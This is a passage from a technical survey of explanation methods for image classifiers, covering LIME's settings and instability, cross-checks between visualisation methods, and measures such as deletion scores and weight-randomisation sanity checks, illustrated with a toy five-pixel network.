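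For large networks, the theory connects LIME with integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages the gradient along a straight path between the image and its replacement. Garreau and Mardaoui summed the integrated gradients over each patch for 1000 ImageNet photographs and compared the top five patches with LIME's. The overlap, measured as the number of shared patches divided by the number of patches in either list, was between 0.35 and 0.43 for three large networks, or about three shared patches out of five. Random choice would give 0.05. For a small network with one hidden layer, tested on CIFAR-10, the overlap was 0.99. LIME often picks out the same regions as a gradient method, but less reliably as the network becomes more complex.

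### Choosing the patches

LIME gives each patch a single coefficient, so opposite effects inside a patch cancel. If we split the bright bar P in the five-pixel image so that pixels 2, 3 and 5 are separate patches, with a fill of 0, their coefficients are 0.5, −0.25 and 1.25. Pixel 3 counts against the class, but P's coefficient of 0.25 hid this.

Standard segmentation programs group pixels by colour and position, without identifying objects. *LIMEcraft* (2021) found the resulting patches unacceptable for noisy images and partly hidden objects, and it lets the user outline a region by hand, such as a skin lesion. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, automate this with DSEG-LIME, which replaces the usual program with Segment Anything, a large model trained to outline objects. DSEG-LIME drops segments smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a hierarchy of wholes and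 parts, so a user can get a coefficient for a whole car and then separate ones for its doors and windscreen.

Knab and colleagues tested this on several networks trained on ImageNet. They report that it outperformed older segmentation programs on several measures of explanation quality and gave patches that people recognise more easily. They also acknowledge that an explanation can seem intuitive without matching how the model works. Patches shaped like objects make every explanation look as if the network detected whole objects, even when it used only part of one. The bright bar is such an object, and keeping it in one patch hides the negative effect of pixel 3.

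### Filling the gaps

The default fill works badly on patches of uniform colour, because painting such a patch with its mean changes nothing. In the five-pixel image, a segmentation that followed brightness exactly would make pixel 1, the bar, pixel 4 and pixel 5 separate patches. Every altered copy would then be identical to the original, and all the coefficients would be zero.

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) describe a photograph that InceptionV3, a later version of Inception, labels "band-aid", although LIME does not rank the plaster as the most important patch. They tried eight fixed fills, including black, the mean colour of the whole image and the mean colour of neighbouring patches, but none made LIME rank the plaster first. They suggest that a fill can fail because it resembles the original patch or because the outline of the gap still reveals what was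 there.

A painted-over photograph also looks unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may respond to the flat patches themselves. One remedy is inpainting, in which a second network fills the gap with plausible content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) introduced this as LIME-G. LILI, a method from Lindl and colleagues, uses a newer inpainting network called LaMa, and it does rank the plaster first.

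To measure realism, they compared 10,000 real photographs with five altered copies of each. The Fréchet inception distance measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of an Inception network, so lower values mean that the altered copies are more like the real photographs:

| Fill | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|
| Mean colour of the patch | 30.5 |
| Inpainting with LIME-G's older network | 56.5 |
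| Inpainting with LaMa | 6.7 |

The older inpainting network did worse than plain colour, so the choice of network matters. But even a good network can paint back the object that was meant to be removed. In a photograph of three rose hips, the patch did not quite cover the fruit, and LaMa used the visible edges to restore it. The class probability stayed high, which made the rose hips seem unimportant. Enlarging the patch by 8 pixels on each side removed them, and the probability fell sharply. An inpainted explanation therefore depends on both the classifier and the inpainting network, and a user should look at some of the altered copies before trusting the coefficients.

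### The kernel and the quality of the fit

Under the software's default settings, most of the copies do not stay close to the original image, although "local" is part of LIME's name. The segmentation program divides a typical ImageNet photograph into about 60 patches. Each copy keeps each patch with probability one half, so nearly all copies keep between 20 and 40 patches. The default kernel has a width of 0.25 and gives these copies weights between roughly 0.24 and 0.76. Copies missing only one or two patches would have weights close to 1, but they practically never occur. The linear model is therefore fitted mostly to photographs with about half of their area painted over. The 2016 procedure first draws the number of patches at random, so more of its copies are close to the original.

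The kernel's width also changes the coefficients. In the five-pixel network with a fill of 0, the default kernel gives almost no weight to the copy with both patches off. Without the ridge penalty, the coefficients become 0.5 for P and 1.5 for Q, the same as the drops from occlusion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the kernel as one of the assumptions that define what an attribution means. One kernel makes the coefficients equal to Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a patch's effect over every order in which the patches could be switched on. In this example, they are 0.25 for P and 1.25 for Q, the same as the coefficients with equal weights.

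Making the kernel very narrow does not solve the problem, because the surrogate can degenerate as the width approaches zero, as Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *s-LIME*. With ridge regression, all the altered copies get weights near zero, so the penalty outweighs the data and pulls the coefficients towards zero.

Tuning LIME can help in a particular application. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025) adapted LIME to networks that learn to outline a new kind of object from a few examples. It searched over the number of patches, the type of regression (lasso or ridge) and the kernel width, and got the best result with 160 patches, ridge regression and a width of 0.5. These settings were the best for one network, one dataset and one measure, so they aren't a general default.

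The surrogate also has to suit the output. In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) studied networks that predict angles. A linear model fitted directly to angles treats a change from 359 degrees to 1 degree as a jump of 358 degrees, although the direction has moved by only 2. So they fitted one ridge regression to the sine and another to the cosine, then combined the coefficients. Class scores don't wrap around, but they can still be far from linear.

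We can check for this by comparing the classifier's scores with the surrogate's, since LIME computes both. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the linear model reproduces. In the five-pixel network with a fill of 0, R² is 0.96 for patches P and Q, but only 0.45 when we split the bar in two. A weighted sum cannot represent the interaction between pixels 2 and 3, which each make a thin line alone but a broader bar together. The finer patches revealed the negative effect of pixel 3 but made the surrogate much less accurate.

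*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) argues that LIME maps are meaningful only if the fit is good, and therefore measures the fit for every image. This check is useful, but a good fit does not show that the other settings were right. The surrogate for P and Q fits perfectly whether the fill is 1 or the patch mean, yet the two fills give opposite rankings of the patches. Readers need to know the settings as well as the fit. For tissue images, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends always reporting the segmentation method, kernel width and sampling parameters.

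### Random samples and repeatable maps

Two runs of LIME with the same settings can give different explanations. *GLIME* (2023) shows an image for which two random seeds gave clearly different explanations even with 16,384 copies each, sixteen times the software's default. The R² for this image was close to zero. Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee is not much help in practice because the number of copies it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of patches and with exp(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. Real runs may settle much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will with 1000 copies.

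The shape detector helps explain the instability. If a classifier needs all of an object that covers ten patches, a random copy keeps the whole object about once in 1024 tries. A run with 1000 copies would contain about one informative example, and the other patches kept in it would be random. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) reports that LIME sometimes fails to identify any relevant region and returns tiny, almost equal coefficients, as expected in such a case.

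Bora and colleagues studied two kinds of inconsistency between runs, changes in the sign of a patch's coefficient and changes in its rank. Their remedy, SLICE, refits the surrogate 10,000 times on random resamples of the altered copies and discards patches whose sign is not stable. It also blurs patches instead of blacking them out, using the blur strength that gives the best linear fit for the image. They ran it 20 times per image on 50 photographs from each of two datasets, with InceptionV3 and ResNet-50. SLICE was significantly more consistent than LIME for both networks and both datasets. The blur alone improved consistency more than discarding patches did. *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'* (2025) confirmed the gain in consistency in experiments that included a third dataset.

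The evidence that SLICE is also more faithful is weaker. Bora and colleagues removed patches in order of importance and checked whether the class probability fell, as it should. They estimate that it would move the wrong way for 32 to 41 per cent of images with LIME, depending on the network and dataset, and for none with SLICE. But they removed patches by blurring them, as SLICE does. LIME's coefficients described what happens when patches turn black, so the test partly measured the difference between blurring patches and blackening them.

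*MindfulLIME* (Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar, 2025) removes LIME's randomness by switching off neighbouring patches in a fixed sequence and keeping the copies on which the classifier is confident enough. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar explained 200 chest X-rays ten times each and report a stability of 100 per cent, while LIME remained unstable even with 4000 copies. They define stability as the overlap between the highlighted patches and the boxes that radiologists drew. However, the figure makes sense only as agreement between runs, because 100 per cent overlap would mean a perfect match with every box, which their separate measure of localisation does not show.

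Any procedure without random steps gives the same output for the same input every time, and so does ordinary LIME with a fixed random seed. The more informative result is that MindfulLIME's highlights were closer than LIME's to the radiologists' boxes with all three segmentation programs tested. Running ordinary LIME with several seeds is more useful than fixing one, because patches that keep their sign and rank across runs are less likely to be products of chance.

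## What was learned by using several methods on one network

Rerunning LIME with new seeds tests only whether its explanations agree with each other. Applying a different method to the same trained network may produce a result that contradicts what a viewer concluded from the first method's picture. But the second method may also measure something different and leave the first conclusion untested. Published studies contain examples of both outcomes.

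### The strongest feature and the region that decides the label

Zeiler and Fergus combined deconvolution with occlusion on three photographs. For each one, they deconvolved the strongest of the 256 feature maps in layer 5. They then moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded how the map's total activity, the probability of the correct label and the most probable label changed.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest feature map responded to the dog's face, which was also the region the label depended on. Covering the face lowered both the map's activity and the probability of "pomeranian", and with the ball still visible, the most probable label was "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest map responded to the text, but the label depended most on the wheel. In a photograph with several objects, the strongest map responded to people's faces, but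 covering a dog lowered the probability of the correct label. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many feature maps, so the strongest one need not determine the label.

The feature map's activity dropped whenever the square covered the region shown in the projection, and Zeiler and Fergus conclude that this validates their other projections too. The result supports the location of three projections but not the patterns they show, because any picture that marked the right place would have passed. The class probabilities, measured in the same test, showed whether the strongest feature was the main reason for the label, which the projections could not show, and in two of the three photographs it was not.

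The same thing happens with filter B in the five-pixel network. Setting the bright bar to 0 lowers the sum of B's pooled values from 6 to 1, so B's projection passes the activity test. But the class score depends more on pixel 5, and removing that pixel doesn't change B's pooled values.

Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to test whether the network relates the same body part in different photographs, which a projection of one image cannot show. They covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs facing the camera and recorded which features rose and which fell. They compared these changes between photographs with a measure that is lower for more similar changes. In layer 5 it was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye, 0.079 for the nose and 0.107 for random regions. Covering an eye therefore changed the features more consistently from dog to dog than covering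 random regions did. The result for the nose is less clear because its margin of error overlaps with that of the random regions. In layer 7 the difference nearly disappeared, perhaps because the upper layers do more to distinguish breeds.

### Live images and a unit's top nine

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, by Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, came with a program that displays several views of one channel side by side. The network is nearly identical to AlexNet. When the user selects a channel, the program shows its activation map for a live webcam image, a deconvolution of that activation, nine synthetic images, the nine training images that activate the channel most, and the deconvolutions of those nine. The user can move objects in front of the camera and watch the map change.

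The top nine images for channel 151 in the fifth convolutional layer were all human faces, so a viewer would probably have called it a human face detector. But it also responded to a cat in front of the webcam and to a photograph of lions. Channel 2 responded most strongly to dog faces. It was also active over the flowers on a blanket in the live image, although neither its top nine images nor their deconvolutions contained flowers. The methods gave consistent results for channel 111. Its top images were all cats, its synthetic images had catlike fur and ears, and it responded strongly to the live cat.

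The top nine images for a unit come from about 1.3 million training images, so they show only what activates it most strongly. Deconvolution cannot correct this, because it starts from the same nine images. Webcam input could, because the user chose what to show the camera without regard to the ranking. The synthetic images for channel 2 contain hints of flowers, but these are weaker evidence, because a flower is easier to see in an ambiguous picture after learning that the unit responds to flowers. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) later used the same trained weights to study the different types of feature that a single unit responds to.

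When a live webcam scene contained no object from the 1000 ImageNet classes, camera noise alone noticeably changed the class probabilities and the activations in the fully connected layers. The fifth-layer detectors for faces, shoulders and text were much steadier.

Yosinski and colleagues conclude that the combined views give a better understanding of a unit than any one method. They didn't test this with users, and they chose the units they describe. The responses to the cat and the flowers are still solid counterexamples, because they are measured activations, not interpretations of a picture.

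### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Guided Grad-CAM to produce images that are both finely detailed and specific to one class. It multiplies a guided-backpropagation image by an enlarged Grad-CAM map. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, Grad-CAM alone locates the cat but cannot show why the network chose "tiger cat" over other kinds of cat. The combined image shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog. Deconvolution can be used in place of guided backpropagation, but they preferred guided backpropagation because its images were generally less noisy.

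One study tested whether people could tell which class a picture was made for. It used AlexNet and VGG-16, both trained further on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. The researchers chose 90 pairs of an image and a category from photographs with exactly two labelled categories, and made four pictures for each pair. They then asked 43 crowd workers which of the two categories each picture showed, and collected nine answers per picture.

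| Correct answers (%) | Alone | Multiplied by Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 53.33 | 61.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44 | 61.23 |

Guessing between two categories would be right about half the time. Neither method was much use for this task on its own, which fits the evidence that these pictures barely change with the class. Multiplying the pictures by the Grad-CAM map helped, although workers still chose the wrong category in almost four cases out of ten. Selvaraju and colleagues call Guided Grad-CAM the best of the four, but they report the same 61.23 per cent for deconvolution with Grad-CAM, so one of the figures may be wrong.

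The study shows what Grad-CAM adds to the fine pictures, but it didn't test Grad-CAM on its own, so it can't show whether the fine pictures add anything in return. Another measurement in the same paper suggests that they add little. It compared heatmaps with occlusion maps on 2510 photographs using rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank all regions in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Guided backpropagation scored 0.168, Grad-CAM 0.254 and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two, 0.261.

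In a second user study, 54 workers saw visualisations from AlexNet and VGG-16 for photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, and judged which network seemed more reliable. They used a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16, the more accurate network. The average score was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, so workers favoured VGG-16 even without Grad-CAM. They may have been judging how clear the visualisations looked, since Grün and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produces more sharply focused ones for networks with lower error rates. If so, they favoured VGG-16 for a reason that wouldn't necessarily help anyone judge an individual prediction.

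Guided Grad-CAM also inherits a weakness from guided backpropagation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not, in any network or dataset tested. The outlines from guided backpropagation probably dominate the product so strongly that changes in the coarse Grad-CAM map are barely visible. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that such checks must remove confounding factors to isolate the network's influence. On tasks designed to do this, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well. The choice of task may therefore explain part of the failure, but a user who wants to know what a particular network learned still has reason to look at the Grad-CAM map separately.

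In the five-pixel network, the Grad-CAM map is (1, 0.5). Enlarged to five pixels, it becomes (1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5):

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Enlarged Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| Score after setting the pixel to 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

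Pixel 3 stays at zero in the product because guided backpropagation had already set it to zero. The product also makes pixel 2 twice as important as pixel 5, although removing pixel 2 raises the score and removing pixel 5 reduces it to zero. Guided backpropagation at least gave the two pixels equal values. Here the product is a worse guide to the effect of removing a pixel, even though it looks more specific than either of its sources.

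### Attaching pictures to attributions

When Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced a project that combined neuron visualisation with attribution, they wrote that earlier work on synthetic pictures had not shown how neurons connect to what the network does in practice. The full article, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), demonstrates several combinations of methods on GoogLeNet.

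The simplest is a semantic dictionary. At a chosen position in a photograph, it lists the units in a layer from most to least active and puts a synthetic picture beside each one. The user sees a picture that looks like a floppy ear or a dog's snout, instead of learning only that "neuron 538" fired. The pictures preserve distinctions that a word would lose. For instance, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to respond to slightly different lengths and degrees of droopiness.

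A semantic dictionary shows which units are active but not which ones matter to the label. To estimate this, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues multiply each activation by its gradient, as HiResCAM does. Adding up the products over all units gives a map of important positions, and adding them up over all positions gives a ranking of units. In the five-pixel network, the gradient is 1.5 in both cells of A and −0.5 in both cells of B:

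| | Left cell | Right cell | Total for the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Filter B | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Total for the cell | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A semantic dictionary for the left cell would list B first, because its activation is 4 and A's is 2. Ranking by contribution puts A first and shows that B counts against the class. Summing the contributions by cell hides B's negative effect, while summing them by unit hides where each effect occurs. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues make the same point about large networks, where there are too many individual terms to read and either sum can leave out important information.

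They compromise by finding groups of units that tend to be active in the same places. They arrange the activations in a table with one row per position and one column per channel, then use non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate the table with a few groups. Each group has a map of positions, which can be shown as a heatmap, and a mixture of channels, which can be shown as a synthetic picture. The groups apply only to the photograph they were made from.

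For a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, the combined display shows that GoogLeNet detects a floppy ear and that this detection supports the label "Labrador retriever". A heatmap alone would have marked the ear without showing what mattered about it, and a synthetic image of what the detector responds to would not have connected it to the label.

The explanation depends on both the pictures of units and the estimates of their contributions, and Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues discuss the weaknesses of each. A single picture can misrepresent a polysemantic unit. The contributions are exact in the five-pixel network but approximate in the middle of GoogLeNet, because later layers can combine features in nonlinear ways. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues consider attribution between neighbouring layers reliable and believe, from experience, that the problem is not severe between layers further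 apart. They call their interfaces speculative and give no measurements of accuracy. One could test the floppy-ear explanation by switching off the detector and measuring how far the Labrador score falls, as Shu did with channels and Birman cats.

### Three methods on five apple classifiers

In *Deep Learning-Based Intelligent Apple Variety Classification System and Model Interpretability Analysis*, Yu, Lu and Xue (2023) applied three methods to each of five networks. They retrained AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, all pre-trained on ImageNet, to distinguish 13 classes of apple. Each photograph shows a single apple on a white background. AlexNet classified 96.1 per cent of the 1872 test images correctly, VGG-19 100 per cent, and the ResNets between 99.0 and 99.3 per cent.

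The researchers made synthetic images for the class outputs, activation maps of the last convolutional layer for one randomly chosen apple per class, and LIME maps for a single apple. They measured accuracy carefully but judged all the explanations by eye.

The synthetic images had repeating patterns for AlexNet and random stripes for VGG-19. The ResNet images were abstract and hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues conclude that the networks understand the same apples in different ways. This may be true, but synthetic images also depend on the starting point and the regulariser, and the researchers report no repeated runs to show how much the images vary for a single network.

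They also point out that Golden 3 and Granny Smith apples look alike but have clearly different synthetic images in every network, and suggest that the networks learned the true differences between the varieties. Their own accuracy figures cast doubt on this for AlexNet. The precision and recall they report imply that AlexNet missed 28 of the 144 Granny Smith test images and wrongly labelled 28 images as Golden 3, so it probably mistook about a fifth of the Granny Smiths for Golden 3. Very different synthetic images can maximise two class outputs that still give similar scores to a photograph of an ordinary apple.

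In the activation maps, AlexNet and VGG-19 were most active along the outlines of the apples, while the ResNets were active over the whole fruit. Yu and colleagues conclude that AlexNet and VGG-19 classify apples by contour or shape and the ResNets by the entire region. The pattern is interesting, and it comes from 13 apples rather than one, but there are several problems with the conclusion:

- A raw activation map does not show what the class score depends on.
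- The difference coincides with a difference in resolution. The last convolutional maps have 13 × 13 cells in AlexNet and 14 × 14 in VGG-19, but only 7 × 7 in the ResNets. A thin outline is harder to separate from the inside of an apple on the coarser grid.
- VGG-19 distinguished Golden 3 from Granny Smith without a single error, although Yu and colleagues describe the two as similar in shape. Contours alone are unlikely to explain this.

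LIME could have tested the claim about contours, but its result was inconclusive. For the one apple, a Granny Smith, AlexNet's most important patches were in the upper right of the fruit rather than all the way around its outline. Patches near the edge contain both outline and skin, so LIME cannot show which of them the network used. The important patches differed between the five networks, but without repeated runs, some of these differences could come from LIME's random sampling.

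Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why the networks focus on different regions, and attribute this to deep learning being a "black box". They could have tested whether AlexNet and VGG-19 relied on contours by painting the inside of every test apple a uniform colour, keeping its outline, and measuring the accuracy again. If the two networks did rely on contours, they should have lost much less accuracy than the ResNets.

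Alzubaidi, Salhi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy deep learning framework for the detection of abnormalities*, used a similar set of methods on shoulder X-rays but also altered some of the images. One network, pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on shoulders, correctly labelled an X-ray abnormal with high confidence, but its Grad-CAM map highlighted areas outside the region an expert had circled. When they removed the background, the network gave the wrong label, again with high confidence. On another X-ray, removing some printed letters changed a correct answer to a wrong one. A network that had also been trained on X-rays of other bones still answered correctly when the letters were removed.

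These are selected examples, and removing the background from an X-ray makes it look unlike the training images, which could itself cause an error. But if the label had stayed the same, the heatmap would have been much weaker grounds for suspicion. The apple study has no comparable test.

### Corrections and additional pictures

The clearest corrections came from measuring the network's response to a new or altered image. Occlusion showed that the strongest layer-5 feature did not explain the label given to the car image, and webcam images showed that channel 151 detected more than human faces. Removing the background of the X-ray supported the first method, but it was still a real test because the result could have contradicted that method.

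Using three methods in the apple study mostly produced more pictures, because the study did not use any of them to test a conclusion drawn from another. The same is true of a comparison in which Grün and colleagues applied several methods to one VGG-16, using photographs of an indigo bunting and a saxophone. They concluded that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest view of the features important for the label. Its pictures are sharper, but the comparison did not test whether the features they show more sharply are the ones important for the label.

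Guided Grad-CAM and the GoogLeNet displays fall in between. Guided backpropagation is known not to distinguish between classes. Multiplying it by Grad-CAM corrected this, and the user study measured the improvement. For GoogLeNet, attribution can correct the impression that the most active unit matters most, as it does for filter B. The floppy-ear explanation, however, remains a hypothesis until someone changes the detector's activation and measures the effect on the label.

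## Measured comparisons of heatmaps on shared networks

Removing the background of an X-ray tests one explanation of one image. To compare methods more generally, researchers apply them to the same trained network on hundreds or thousands of images and score every heatmap. Scoring requires a value for each pixel or region of an image, which deconvolution, class activation maps and LIME all provide. Neuron visualisation produces a new image instead of ranking the pixels of an existing one, so the measures below do not apply to it.

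### The measures and what they miss

Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with the ones the heatmap ranks highest, and records the class score after each step. If those pixels matter to the prediction, the score falls quickly, so a lower average is better. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred image, so a higher average is better.

Both measures depend on what replaces the missing pixels. In the five-pixel network, Grad-CAM ranks the left of the image above the right. LIME with a fill of 0 ranks the right-hand patch (pixels 4–5) above the left-hand one (pixels 1–3). The table shows what happens when deletion removes the two patches in each order:

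| Fill used in the test | Patch removed first | Score at start, after one patch, after both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left (Grad-CAM) | 1.5, 1, 0 | 0.83 |
| 0 | Right (LIME) | 1.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the patch | Left (Grad-CAM) | 1.5, −0.5, −2.25 | −0.42 |
| Mean of the patch | Right (LIME) | 1.5, −0.25, −2.25 | −0.33 |

LIME scores better than Grad-CAM with a fill of 0, and Grad-CAM scores better with the patch mean, although the heatmaps are the same in both tests. LIME also used a fill of 0 in the image copies from which it computed its ranking, so the test that favours it repeats the operation that produced the ranking.

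The shape of the removed area also affects deletion scores. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested a coarse and a fine version of their own map on brain scans. The fine version did slightly better on insertion (0.847 against 0.845) but clearly worse on deletion (0.510 against 0.453). They suggest that a fine map removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing a solid patch. A small lead over random maps is weak evidence that a map is good. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), maps from a ResNet-34 with entirely random weights did a little better on deletion than maps of pure noise.

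Faithfulness correlation replaces a random set of pixels, adds up the heatmap's values for that set and records how far the class score falls. It repeats this for several random sets, then correlates the heatmap totals with the falls. Faithfulness estimate removes pixels in the heatmap's order, one group at a time, and correlates the heatmap values with the falls. Both range from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Like deletion, both depend on the values used to fill in the removed pixels. If the groups are small, the class score may barely change, and the correlation is then mostly noise.

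The pointing game counts how often the highest point of a heatmap falls inside a box around the labelled object. It ignores the rest of the map and is easy to pass when the object is large. The energy-based version computes the share of the map's total value that falls on the object, ideally measured within its exact outline.

Object size affects both versions. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's peak hit the target in 89 per cent of photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, where objects cover 44 per cent of the image on average, but in 20 per cent of brain scans, where tumours cover about 3 per cent. They also calculated lift, which is the share of the map's energy on the target divided by the share of the image the target covers. A uniform map has a lift of 1. Grad-CAM's median lift was 1.53 on the photographs and 1.65 on the scans, so the maps beat chance by a similar factor.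 But a perfect map would have a lift of about 2.25 for an average object in the photographs and about 30 for an average tumour, so Grad-CAM fell much further short on the scans.

Localisation measures also assume that the network's evidence lies on the object. A heatmap that correctly showed a network relying on background snow would score badly. Testers can be sure what a heatmap should highlight only if they have planted the evidence themselves, such as a trigger.

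Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the heatmap across a set of small random changes to the image. Lower is better, but a heatmap that never changes gets a perfect score even if it explains nothing. For methods that use random samples, such as LIME, the score can also include differences that would appear between two runs on the same image. Computing time is simple to measure, but for LIME and occlusion it depends on how many altered copies of the image the user requests.

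### An early test that included deconvolution

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, compared deconvolution, the gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the class score and passes it down through the network. Each unit divides what it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If input i contributed z_ij to unit j, and R_j is the share of the score that has reached unit j, the basic rule is

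R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

In the five-pixel network, LRP gives (0, 2, −2, 0, 1.5), which adds up to the class score of 1.5. It shows that pixel 3 counts against the class, which the deconvnet's picture, (−1.5, 1.5, 0, −1.5, 1.5), did not. But LRP gives pixel 2 the largest share even though setting that pixel to 0 raises the score to 2.5, so shares that add up exactly do not necessarily predict the effect of removing a pixel.

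Samek and colleagues used each heatmap to rank squares of 9 × 9 pixels, then replaced the top 100 with random values, one after another, altering 15.7 per cent of the image. They averaged the fall in the class score over all the steps. They used 5040 images from each of three collections. They tested the ImageNet images on a network trained on ImageNet, and the images from two scene collections, MIT Places and SUN397, on a network trained on MIT Places.

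LRP produced the largest fall on all three collections, followed by deconvolution and then the gradient. On SUN397, removing squares in the order given by the gradient produced a smaller fall than removing them in random order. Samek and colleagues point out that the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and that the network had not been trained on SUN397 images.

All five researchers had helped to develop LRP, and one detail of the comparison favoured it. When they combined the three colour channels, they dropped the signs of the gradient and deconvolution values but kept the signs of the LRP values. A square that counted against the class could therefore rank near the top of the gradient and deconvolution maps.

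Deconvolution's second place also doesn't show that its maps are specific to the class. A map that outlines every edge would concentrate the damage in the most detailed parts of a photograph, which would probably lower the score for almost any label. An edge detector would have been a more informative baseline than random order. The gradient beat the deconvnet in Mahendran and Vedaldi's segmentation test, but the two results don't conflict, because that test measured how well a map separates an object from its background.

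### Replacing the trained weights

Some heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no network, so in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced trained weights with random ones in Inception v3 and in small networks for digits and clothing. They also trained small networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95 per cent of the training images. If a method explains what the network learned, its heatmaps should change in both tests.

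We can do the same to the class weights of the five-pixel network, replacing 3 and −1 with, say, 1 and −2:

| | Original weights (3, −1) | New weights (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| Gradient | (−1.5, 1, −1, −2, 1.5) | (−0.5, −0.5, −2, −1.5, 0.5) |
| Deconvnet and guided backpropagation | (−1.5, 1.5, 0, −1.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0.5) |
| Grad-CAM | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

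The gradient's pattern changes and the Grad-CAM heatmap goes blank. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation give the same picture as before, only fainter, and rescaling for display would remove that difference.

In the large networks too, the gradient and Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Results were mixed for integrated gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the image. The outline of a bird remained visible in both after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3, because both methods multiply by the image. However, the signs of the values changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. Grad-CAM's success also depends on the measure. By structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two pictures, its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided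 backpropagation.

Sarpong and Commey list deconvolution among the methods that failed this check, but Adebayo and colleagues did not test deconvolution or LIME. They only cite Nie and colleagues' results for deconvolution.

Later papers disputed what the check shows. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that many test images contain a single object in the centre. A trained network and a random one may both respond to that object, so even a good method could produce similar heatmaps for both. To avoid this, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Their few examples are enough to show that guided backpropagation can reflect training.

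Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that a method can also pass for a bad reason. Structural similarity contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two heatmaps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both heatmaps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, so pure noise appears to be highly sensitive to the weights. Gradient maps are noisy, which improves their result.

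They add that heatmaps from before and after randomisation should be somewhat similar. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights higher up can make the output depend on it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark in both cases. After one layer of a ResNet-34 was randomised, the class scores still correlated with the original scores because the shortcut connections carry information around that layer. In an occlusion test that replaced regions with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and LRP clearly beat the gradient, although they do worse in the randomisation check. Several of these researchers helped develop LRP, but their argument about noise is mathematical and doesn't depend on which method they prefer.

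The randomisation check is more useful for finding methods that ignore the classifier than for ranking the rest. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised only the final part of a classifier, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was 1.00 for Eigen-CAM, 0.92 for LayerCAM, 0.68 for Grad-CAM++, 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for HiResCAM. When they randomised more layers, the differences between most of the gradient-based methods became smaller than the variation between random draws. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that results may also depend on how the random weights are drawn. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the objections to the check and uses it only alongside other tests.

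### Grad-CAM, LIME and nine other methods on ResNet-50

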